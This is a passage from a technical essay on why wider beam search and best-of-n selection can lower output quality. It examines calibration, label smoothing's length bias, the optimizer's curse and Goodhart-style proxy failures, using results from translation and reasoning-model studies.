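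Another difficulty is that the correction suppresses early end tokens, much as a length correction does. Kumar and Sarawagi call length normalisation "arguably a hack" and consider their own correction more principled. They have a point, because theirs is based on how often sentences end, not on tuning the score for BLEU. Human translators rarely stop halfway through a sentence, so an accurate model should give stopping there a very low probability. But their results combine the end-token step with the general temperature step, so they don't show whether calibrating all the other tokens contributed anything.

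The Transformer's improvement may have a similar explanation. This model was underconfident, so the correction used temperatures below 1, which raise the probabilities of the most probable tokens. A long translation contains more of these tokens than a short one, so its likelihood rises more.

Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it applies one temperature to every token and does not treat sentence endings specially. In Kumar and Sarawagi's experiments, it cut ECE in all five recurrent models about as well as their own method did, but the Transformer's ECE rose from 2.9 to 5.4. At default search settings, BLEU fell in five of the six models. These drops of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to show that calibration hurts, but better token calibration brought no visible benefit. Kumar and Sarawagi did not report how the temperature-scaled models performed with wider beams.

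This treatment might not help, because calibrating an overconfident model means using a temperature above 1, which flattens its probabilities and makes long outputs less likely relative to short ones. Suppose a good translation has twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, and stopping immediately has a probability of 0.01. The translation's likelihood is about 0.36, or 36 times that of the empty output. If we treat each prediction as a choice between two options for simplicity, a temperature of 1.13 changes the 0.95 to 0.931 and the 0.01 to 0.017. The translation is then only 14 times as likely as the empty output, so a wide search is closer to returning the empty output even though the probabilities may be more accurate.

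The temperature of 1.13 comes from *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019). They trained two English–German Transformers, one with label smoothing and one without. The unsmoothed model had a token-level ECE of 5.6 points, which this temperature reduced to 1.8, close to the smoothed model's 1.9. Raising the temperature also narrowed the gap in BLEU score, but the smoothed model still scored higher. Müller and colleagues conclude that calibration only partly explains the benefit of label smoothing. They did not compare beam widths, so the experiment is evidence about translation quality in general more than about the curse.

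Good token calibration may not prevent the curse either. Kumar and Sarawagi briefly checked a seventh model, for English–French, and found it well calibrated. Myle Ott and colleagues studied a model of this kind in 2018 and attributed part of the fall in quality at wide beams to copied sentences in the training data.

### Calibration on the model's own text

Beam search rarely extends perfectly correct text, so inference calibration may matter more than token calibration. Wang and colleagues found that inference calibration was far worse, but their automatic scoring counts some acceptable wording as wrong. *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by marking the words of 200 Chinese–English translations by hand and counting only definite mistakes as errors. The model had given high probabilities to 35.8% of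 the wrong words and low probabilities to 24.9% of the acceptable ones. So the miscalibration is real, though its measured size depends on how researchers count errors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether miscalibration affects wide searches by training English–German Transformers with different safeguards against overfitting. These included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and graduated label smoothing, which they invented. Graduated label smoothing uses a first model's confidence to set each token's smoothing share: 0.3 where confidence is above 0.7, zero where it is below 0.3, and 0.1 in between.

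| Training | Inference ECE, width 10 | BLEU, width 10 | BLEU, width 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 25.49 | 23.03 | 22.90 | −0.13 |
| Label smoothing only | 14.99 | 24.51 | 24.58 | +0.07 |
| Dropout only | 20.75 | 27.52 | 26.93 | −0.59 |
| Both | 14.26 | 27.65 | 27.68 | +0.03 |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 5.07 | 27.76 | 28.07 | +0.31 |

The best-calibrated model gained most from the wider beam, as expected if miscalibration causes the fall, and adding label smoothing to dropout removed a loss of 0.59 BLEU points. But the worst-calibrated model lost only 0.13 points, less than a much better calibrated one, and all the changes were well under one point. The results somewhat support the idea that calibration helps at wide beams, but they don't show a close relationship between calibration and the change in BLEU.

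Larger models translated better but were worse calibrated. Deepening both the encoder, which reads the source, and the decoder, which writes the translation, raised BLEU at beam width 10 from 27.65 to 28.86 and inference ECE from 14.26 to 14.99. Increasing the beam width to 100 lowered the larger model's BLEU by 0.22 points. When Wang and colleagues deepened only the encoder, BLEU reached 29.09, ECE barely changed at 14.28, and the wider beam raised BLEU by 0.20 points. Widening the network had similar effects to deepening it.

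Comparing the two sets of experiments weakens this evidence that miscalibration causes the fall. The model with both halves deepened lost quality at an ECE of 14.99, but the small model with label smoothing alone improved slightly at the same ECE. Either something else about the networks matters, or the differences are too small to interpret.

Inference ECE also partly measures translation quality, because researchers calculate it from the confidence and accuracy of the output the search returns. If a wide search finds text that is highly probable but wrong, confidence stays high, accuracy falls and ECE rises. In the experiments above, ECE rose with the wider beam for every model. A high ECE at width 100 can therefore result from the fall in quality rather than cause it.

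Another finding by Wang and colleagues suggests how underconfidence might shorten outputs. When they sorted errors by type, they found that tokens given too little probability were somewhat more likely to occur with missing words than with wrong or superfluous ones. Such tokens were also more common in the first third of a sentence. A low probability early on reduces the likelihood of every translation that continues from there, which could leave a shorter translation as the most probable. However, the associations are weak and do not show whether the low probabilities or the missing words came first.

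### Label smoothing and the bias towards short outputs

Label smoothing often improves token calibration, so on Kumar and Sarawagi's account it should make wide searches safer. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that it can do the reverse. A model that has fully learned the smoothed targets gives each token the probability

$$\hat{p} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

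where $q$ is the accurate probability, $\alpha$ is the smoothing share and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For the probable tokens that make up a normal translation, the last term is negligible. Each such token therefore loses a share $\alpha$ of its probability, and the log-likelihood of $T$ tokens changes by $T\log(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a translation of 20 tokens keeps about 12% of its accurate likelihood, and one of 50 tokens about 0.5%.

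This penalty applies to the empty output at most once. The last term also guarantees the empty output a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, which is about three in a million with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues calculate that any translation longer than 121 tokens must then have a lower likelihood than the empty output, so an exact search of a fully optimised model could never return one, whatever the source.

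*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) found the same mechanism in trained models. Without label smoothing, its German–English model gave human translations an average log-probability of −0.40 per token and the empty output −8.94. At that average, a twenty-token translation scores −8.0, which makes it more probable than the empty output. With label smoothing, the averages were −0.51 and −9.41. Both outputs became less probable, but the twenty-token translation fell further, to −10.2, below the empty output. At a beam width of 512, the share of empty translations on a sample of 200 sentences rose from 43.0% without label smoothing to 52.5% with it.

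*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (Peters and Martins, 2021) measured both properties on the same models. It also tried replacing softmax, the function that normally turns raw scores into probabilities, with entmax, which can give a token exactly zero probability. "Empty wins" in the table is the share of development sentences for which the empty output was more probable than the beam search result. ECE is again measured after correct text and given in percentage points.

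| Training | German–English ECE | German–English, empty wins | Romanian–English ECE | Romanian–English, empty wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 14.6 | 8.1% | 16.6 | 9.1% |
| Softmax with label smoothing of 0.1 | 7.8 | 22.2% | 10.2 | 54.0% |
| Entmax | 12.3 | 0.5% | 13.3 | 0.2% |

Peters and Martins found that label smoothing improved calibration in all six translation directions they tested, but also made the empty output the most probable one more often. Entmax without smoothing improved calibration and made this happen less often, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than that of the smoothed softmax models in every direction. The models with the best token calibration were therefore not the least likely to rank the empty output first. Peters and Martins point out that ECE depends only on the most probable token at each step, whereas an early ending usually comes from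 the many improbable tokens. Label smoothing corrects the probability of the top token but gives too much probability to the improbable ones.

Peters and Martins searched only with a width of 5, so their figures show which outputs a wider search could select, but not how far BLEU would fall. Liang and colleagues measured that fall by comparing widths of 4 and 200 without length normalisation. They also reversed the smoothing in finished models by subtracting a small amount from every token's probability, setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest. In theory the right amount to subtract is $0.1/V$, the share that smoothing added, but they also tried larger amounts. The table gives the BLEU points lost at the wider beam.

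| Direction | No label smoothing | Label smoothing | Smoothing reversed, $0.1/V$ | Smoothing reversed, $100/V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| English–German | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| English–French | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| English–Chinese | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Label smoothing makes the fall worse, but the fall also occurs without it. Models trained without smoothing lost 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.3 for models trained with it. The largest subtraction reduced the average loss to about 1.7 points. However, it was a thousand times larger than the amount that would undo the smoothing, and it worked by removing improbable tokens from the search, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of label smoothing.

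Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing protected quality at beam width 100, which seems to contradict these results. Length correction may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues used a length penalty, and their ordinary English–German Transformer gained 0.5 BLEU points when the beam widened from 4 to 100. Liang and colleagues' searches did not correct for length. When a search does, label smoothing's bias towards short outputs does less damage, and any benefit from reducing overconfidence can show up.

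### Penalising early endings, and a model that is almost always right

If premature endings are the problem, training can target them directly. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, define the oversmoothing rate, which is how often a model gives stopping early a higher probability than finishing the human translation. At each position $t$ before the end, they compare the two:

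$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y_{<t}) > \prod_{t'=t}^{|y|} p(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'})$$

Suppose the human translation is "The meeting was put off until Monday" and the model has reached "off". If it assigns "until", "Monday" and the end token probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of finishing the sentence is their product, 0.108. If stopping after "off" has a probability of 0.15, this position counts as oversmoothed because stopping is more probable than finishing. The oversmoothing rate is the share of such positions, and it ranged from 34% to 56% in the translation systems Kulikov and colleagues tested.

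They then trained these models further with a penalty for every such position. The strongest penalty reduced the rate to 3% in the best case and to 17% in the system that had started at 56%. Output length then stayed roughly constant as the beam widened, and BLEU fell much less. Wide beams still scored below narrow ones, however, and quality at narrow widths did not improve.

The models predicted human translations about as well after this training as before, as measured by perplexity. Two models can therefore fit human text equally well on average but behave very differently under a wide search. Kulikov and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their penalty pushes the probability of an early ending below that of the alternative, regardless of how often early endings actually occur. The experiment supports the explanation based on short outputs, but the remaining fall suggests that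 length is not the only cause.

He and colleagues tested whether the loss in BLEU was related to the model's accuracy. They saved a model every 10,000 training steps up to 300,000 and compared beam sizes of 5 and 100 on each saved version. They found no strong relationship. More accurate versions had better translations among their top 100 candidates, but ranking by likelihood did not select them.

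Their test on memorised training sentences, where the model got about 95% of tokens right, is the closest anyone has come to removing the model's errors. Exact search still did worse than beam search with a beam size of 5 for both English–German and German–English, though the German–English gap shrank from 2.90 BLEU points to 1.72. These searches excluded extremely short outputs, so empty translations cannot explain the remaining gap.

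However, a very accurate model can still be badly calibrated, and He and colleagues did not measure confidence against accuracy. They also trained their model without dropout or label smoothing, and the model that Wang and colleagues trained that way was their worst calibrated on unfamiliar sentences. The experiment shows that the problem persists in a very accurate model, but it does not rule out miscalibration as the cause.

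He and colleagues suggest another reason for the persistence. Training teaches a model to rank the correct next token above other tokens after the same correct text, but it does not compare a token's probability after correct text with its probability after a mistake. In Kumar and Sarawagi's example, nothing in training stops "ok" from having a probability of 0.91 after "It's" while "awesome" has 0.6 after "That's". Both probabilities may even be accurate if one phrase is more predictable than the other.

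### How much calibration explains

Kumar and Sarawagi's recalibration removed about half of a small loss in quality. Liang and colleagues removed about half of a larger one with a correction that went far beyond undoing label smoothing, and training without label smoothing would have avoided only about a quarter of it. All of these changes affected more than calibration. Most also made early endings less probable, and retraining changed the translations in other ways.

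Temperature scaling comes closest to isolating the effect of token calibration, and it produced little or no gain in BLEU. But a higher temperature also makes long outputs less competitive, so even this test is imperfect. No experiment has yet taken one trained model, improved its calibration without changing the balance between long and short outputs, and measured quality at many beam widths on new data.

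Liang and colleagues provide a partial substitute by measuring calibration over sets of outputs. They added up the likelihoods of the 200 outputs that a wide beam found and compared the total with how often the human translation was among them. For the English–French model without label smoothing, the total was 0.098 and the frequency 0.094, so calibration was nearly perfect, but the model still lost 3.4 BLEU points at width 200. For English–German, the total came nearest to the frequency when they subtracted $10/V$ from each probability, but BLEU fell less when they subtracted $100/V$, which made the model overconfident. Totals can match on average while the probabilities of individual outputs are badly wrong, so these results don't rule out miscalibration. They show that a model can look well calibrated over its most probable outputs and still have the curse.

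The best defence of the miscalibration view is that the usual calibration measures don't detect the errors that matter. Shi and colleagues' German–English model, trained with label smoothing, typically gave stopping immediately a probability of about 0.00008. The training data contained no empty translations, so the accurate figure is close to zero. The error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, far too small to affect ECE. But the same model gives a twenty-token translation a probability of about 0.00004, so the error is enough to make the empty output more probable.

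Shi and colleagues made empty translations much rarer by training the model with a different end token for each output length. The model could then learn that the token for length zero never occurs. That token's log-probability fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty German–English translations at beam width 512 dropped from 52.5% to 2.5%. In this narrow sense, wrong probabilities cause the most extreme failure, the empty output. The remaining outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations, and Shi and colleagues did not report their quality.

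These tests all used dedicated translation models, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. In 2024, Yang, Lee and Tadepalli suspected that poor calibration made wide beams return the wrong language, but they changed the search rather than the probabilities. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* studies beam search over reasoning steps. It instead treats errors in the scores as random noise and examines what happens when a search picks the highest score.

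## The view that choosing the highest score selects for error

A search that picks the output with the highest score can choose badly even when the scores are right on average. An output can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it, and the highest-scoring output is usually both good and overrated. On this view, a wider search lowers quality because it is more likely to include an output overrated enough to score highest. Mathematics that predates language models shows that the highest score tends to be too high, but showing that the chosen output gets worse as the search widens requires further assumptions.

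### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose candidate output $i$ has a true quality $q_i$ and a score

$$s_i = q_i + e_i$$

where the error $e_i$ averages zero and is unrelated to quality. If someone picks a candidate before seeing the scores, its score is right on average. The highest score is not, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in decision analysis, where planners estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the planner expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. That average rises to 1.54 with 10 such options and 2.51 with 100. It grows slowly, and *From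 Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives its standard upper limit for $n$ estimates as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

When the options differ in true value, the best option can get the highest score without a favorable error, so the disappointment shrinks. The table shows the results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
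|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error had made the disappointments in the original article too small. At a spacing of 1, the original article gave 0.22. The planner is disappointed in every row because the optimizer's curse inflates the forecast, but the planner's choice is never worse than choosing at random.

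The same is true when quality varies continuously. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is a fixed fraction of its lead in score. The fraction is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this for an AI system that chooses among proposed changes to itself, and points out that animal and plant breeders use the same equation. With a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error, the fraction is one half:

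| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score increasingly overstates quality as the search widens, but quality keeps rising, so this kind of noise cannot cause the beam search curse.

### Goodhart's four types of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant separate these two outcomes in their classification of Goodhart failures. The table shows a regressional failure, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of decision-making agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height. Height correlates with ability, but a team of very tall players will be worse than their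 height alone would suggest. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling this Goodhart's law, because the original law does not seem to be about anything so mild.

In an extremal failure, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. People might also have learned the relationship from a limited range of cases and applied it outside that range. Quality can fall there, and light selection may not reveal the problem beforehand.

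A causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can change students' grades without teaching them anything. In an adversarial failure, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as when people who are paid for dead cobras start breeding cobras.

Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, so they are the relevant ones when a search picks among a fixed model's outputs. But the boundary between them and causal failure is not sharp. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine a score that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on this score produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao et al. expect this to look like a regressional failure in practice.

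### When a high score can be taken at face value

Selection does not always cause disappointment. Let $X$ stand for everything the selection rule uses, including all the candidates and all their scores. Suppose each score equals the candidate's expected quality given all of this information:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}[q_i \mid X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

The rule picks a candidate $I$ from $X$ alone. Fixing $X$ therefore also fixes the winner, and the fact that it won adds no information about its quality. Its expected quality is still its score, and the same holds on average over all the cases the rule might face:

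$$\mathbb{E}[q_I \mid X] = s_I \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}[q_I] = \mathbb{E}[s_I]$$

With such scores, adding candidates to a pool cannot lower expected quality either. The rule could always ignore the new ones, and it picks one of them only if its expected quality is higher. (Beam search is less orderly, since a wider beam can drop a partial output that a narrower one would have finished.)

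*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to turn raw estimates into scores of this kind. The planner uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how good options usually are. This pulls every estimate towards the typical value, and pulls unreliable ones further. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it would halve the winning score from 4.58 to 2.29, which would remove the disappointment but not change the winner.

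The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One output scores 3 with an error that has a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 1.5 with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected qualities are 0.6 and 1.2, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the calculation is often infeasible and is only as good as the prior. They also doubt that a prior can stay reliable when a powerful search has looked for options that seem good according to that prior.

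Ordinary calibration is a weaker property, even when the score estimates the chance that a whole output, rather than a single token, is acceptable. If outputs scored 0.8 are acceptable 80% of the time, that 80% is an average over what may be different kinds of output.

Suppose 100 outputs each have a score of 0.8. Ninety are of one kind, perhaps complete translations, and are right 85% of the time. The other ten, perhaps translations that leave out a clause, are right 35% of the time. Together they are right 76.5 + 3.5 = 80 times out of 100, so the score is perfectly calibrated on this pool. But a search that finds only the second kind will be right 35% of the time, and one that finds equal numbers of both will be right 60% of the time. In translation, a search with a wider beam finds these incomplete outputs more often.

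Average calibration is enough in one special case. If the candidates are independent draws from the pool on which researchers checked the calibration, and the selection rule uses only scores, then the other candidates' scores carry no information about the winner. The score must also be calibrated at every level, including the top. Beam search candidates are not independent draws from such a pool, because beam search does not pick outputs at random and its candidates often share most of their words.

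Measuring calibration after selection can reveal the problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calculates expected calibration error over only the selected answers. Wang and colleagues' inference calibration error is similar because they measured it on the text that beam search returned. Selection for overrated outputs could explain why that error rose with beam width.

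### A formula for the useful width of a search

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Gal Dalal and colleagues used the idea of selection for error to predict how wide a beam should be. They studied models that write out solutions in steps of about a paragraph each. With a beam width of $k$, the search generates $k$ possible next steps for each of the $k$ partial solutions, scores all $n = k^2$ candidates, and keeps the $k$ with the highest scores.

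Their model of one such selection contains one correct candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by a gap $\Delta$, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. The correct candidate gets no such bonus because there is only one of it. The bonus cancels out the gap when

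$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and Dalal and colleagues take this as the largest useful number of candidates. If the gap equals the size of the errors ($\Delta/\sigma = 1$), the limit is 1 + 1.65 = 2.65 candidates. A beam width of 2 already needs four, so no beam search should help. At $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$ the limit is 16.1 candidates, which allows a width of 4. At a ratio of 3 it is 91, which allows a width of 9. A modest improvement in the score therefore allows a much wider search.

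To test this, they ran three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared two scores. The first, perplexity, measures how predictable the reasoning so far is under the model's own probabilities. It averages over tokens, so it does not favour short texts as raw likelihood does. The second came from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors.

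| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen, reward model | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama, reward model | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
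| Mistral, reward model | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

At a width of 1, the model generates one step at a time at a temperature of 0.7, with no selection. Compared with this baseline, selecting by perplexity never improved accuracy by more than 0.1 points, while selecting by the reward model improved it for all three models. Both used the same search procedure, so the choice of score matters.

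The evidence that search with perplexity does harm is weaker. Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9, but the standard errors of these differences are about 3.6 and 3.1 if the widths are treated as independent samples. The gains with the reward model are each about two standard errors. Much of the variation is probably between subjects, and all widths share the same subjects, so comparing widths subject by subject might give a clearer answer.

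Dalal and colleagues also examined Mistral's individual failures on biology questions, where accuracy was 63.0% without selection and 59.7% with a beam width of 4. In 25 cases, the single sample was right and the beam search was wrong, and the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score. They call this reward inversion. In one case, the search discarded a correct path for a wrong one whose score was better by only 0.009.

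This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because beam search picks high scores, so its solutions will usually outscore a single sample whether they are right or wrong. Dalal and colleagues do not report the cases where beam search corrected a wrong sample, which would be a useful comparison. Their finding that the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections is more informative, since it suggests that perplexity often barely distinguished between them.

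The experiment doesn't test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure the gap or the size of the errors. They say that neither is directly observable, and they don't claim to calculate the limit exactly. They inferred from the results that the limit is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the reward model. They didn't find the width at which search with the reward model stops helping, because width 4 was the widest they could run. A single run on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor.

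### Why passing the limit need not lower accuracy

The formula gives the point where the best wrong score is, on average, as high as the correct one. Even then, accuracy can still be higher than that of a single sample. When errors are of equal size and the gap is positive, the top-scored candidate is always right more often than a random one from the same pool.

If the gap is zero, the scores are pure noise and every candidate is equally likely to score highest, so the winner is right as often as a random pick. A positive gap adds the same amount to the score of every correct candidate. Wherever a correct candidate was already winning, a correct one still wins, and in some of the other cases a correct candidate overtakes an incorrect one. The winner is therefore right more often than a random pick.

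For a gap equal to the size of the errors, where the limit is 2.65 candidates, the model gives these results:

| Candidates, one of them correct | Random pick is right | Top score is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% |

Accuracy in the last column falls as the pool grows only because every pool contains just one correct candidate. A model that is right a quarter of the time would, on average, produce 4 correct candidates in a pool of 16 and 25 in a pool of 100. Scoring errors would then raise the scores of some correct candidates too.

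Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse that case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model draws $n$ complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They show that accuracy approaches 100% as $n$ grows if the gap is positive and the errors are normally distributed and of equal size.

Dalal and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call their limit cautious because real pools often contain several correct candidates and beam search keeps more than one, so search may still help beyond the limit. But they also say that searching beyond it degrades performance, which their model does not establish. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, equal random noise at each selection cannot explain them. Either perplexity scores must have favoured wrong steps for some other reason, or steps that scored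 well must have led to worse solutions later.

They suggest subtracting the estimated inflation from the highest score, but have not tested this. With equal errors, subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score would make the scores less inflated without changing which candidate scores highest.

### Errors that do make quality fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for a fall in best-of-$n$ sampling. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of outputs whose score is higher than a share $u$ of the pool, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes outputs at the 99th percentile. The average quality of the winner is then

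$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The term $n u^{n-1}$ is how often the winner comes from each percentile. As $n$ grows, the winner comes more often from the top percentiles, and at $n = 64$ it comes from the top 1% about half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, which means higher-scored outputs are worse there. A fault confined to the top 1% has little effect until $n$ approaches 100, and it may hardly change a measure such as ECE, which averages over the whole pool.

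Random errors that are unrelated to quality can make $Q$ fall if they are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose half of all outputs are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). An output that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. The table shows the chance that an output with a given score is good under three error distributions. The probability density of an error $x$ is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$ in the normal case, $e^{-x}$ in the exponential case and $x^{-3.5}$ in the power-law case, where errors start at 1.

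| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 59% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a high score almost guarantees a good output. With power-law errors, the two are nearly equally common, so a very high score is mostly a sign of an unusually large error and is little evidence of quality.

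El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results of this kind about selecting an ever smaller top share by score. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality within the selected group falls very slowly, and stricter selection keeps helping. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, average quality levels off when errors are exponential, but rises and then falls back towards the average of the unselected pool when errors follow a power law. As a rough guide for errors with such thick tails, they calculate that selecting less than the top 14% is not justified even when the correlation between score and quality is 0.99.

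Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for outputs whose scores exceed a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the errors' tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. They examined two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, including roughly normal scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

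How soon the harm appears depends on how heavy the tails are. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get thinner as its degrees of freedom rise. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell within that range of pool sizes. With 30, it kept rising throughout, though in theory it must eventually fall there too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the most severe failures when scores have moderately heavy tails, though not power-law tails, because the highest score it can reach grows only as a power of $\log n$. Exact search doesn't have this limit, because it finds the maximum over every possible output.

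Even heavy-tailed errors cannot make best-of-$n$ worse than random choice if they are independent of quality, because a better output needs less luck to beat any given score. Best-of-$n$ can therefore do worse than random choice only if the errors depend on quality.

One way for this to happen is that scores are less reliable for bad outputs. Yano and colleagues assume that the scores of correct and wrong outputs are normally distributed with different spreads, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct outputs score higher on average by $\Delta$ but wrong ones vary more, small pools favour correct outputs and large pools favour wrong ones. The best wrong score catches up at about

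$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This resembles Dalal and colleagues' limit, but uses the difference between the spreads instead of the noise itself. For a gap of 1 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. If the wider spread is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000, and if the spreads are equal, there is no crossover. The formula gives the point where the two best scores are equal, so accuracy may peak somewhat earlier or later.

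Gui and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where normal errors were largest for the worst outputs. As selection became stronger, quality first rose and then, in the worst case, fell far below that of random choice. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83% of the time, so a score can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still fail under heavy selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse outputs. Stronger selection then drives average quality towards minus infinity.

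Bad outputs can also score higher on average than good ones. If the errors are equal in both groups, the highest-scoring output in any pool of two or more is then more likely to be bad than a random pick, and larger pools make this more likely still. Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns: as the pool grows, accuracy can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its initial direction depends on whether a correct output usually outscores a wrong one, and its eventual direction depends on which group produces the more extreme high scores.

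### How well this describes likelihood

Translation quality usually rises and then falls as the beam widens, which is consistent with wrong outputs catching up with good ones. But the errors in likelihood are systematic. A trained model gives the same output the same likelihood every time, and how much likelihood overrates an output depends on features such as its length and predictability. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search returned empty translations because likelihood favours short outputs for every source sentence.

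The fall in quality is therefore closer to an extremal failure than to a regressional one, because likelihood stops being a reliable guide among the extreme candidates that a wide beam or an exact search can reach. Errors of this kind also explain why dividing by length fixed the problem for German–English but not for Russian–English in Koehn and Knowles's tests. Dividing by length removes one error that depends on quality and leaves any others in place.

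The most direct evidence that quality falls at the highest probabilities is the likelihood trap, the drop in ratings that Zhang and colleagues found among the most probable GPT-2 texts. Fewer than 0.5% of sampled texts were more probable than those at the ratings peak. Gui and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that picking the most probable of 20 samples would rarely select such a text (at most about one time in ten), while picking from several hundred often would. This prediction about sampling is testable, but beam search could reach such texts sooner because it searches for high-probability text.

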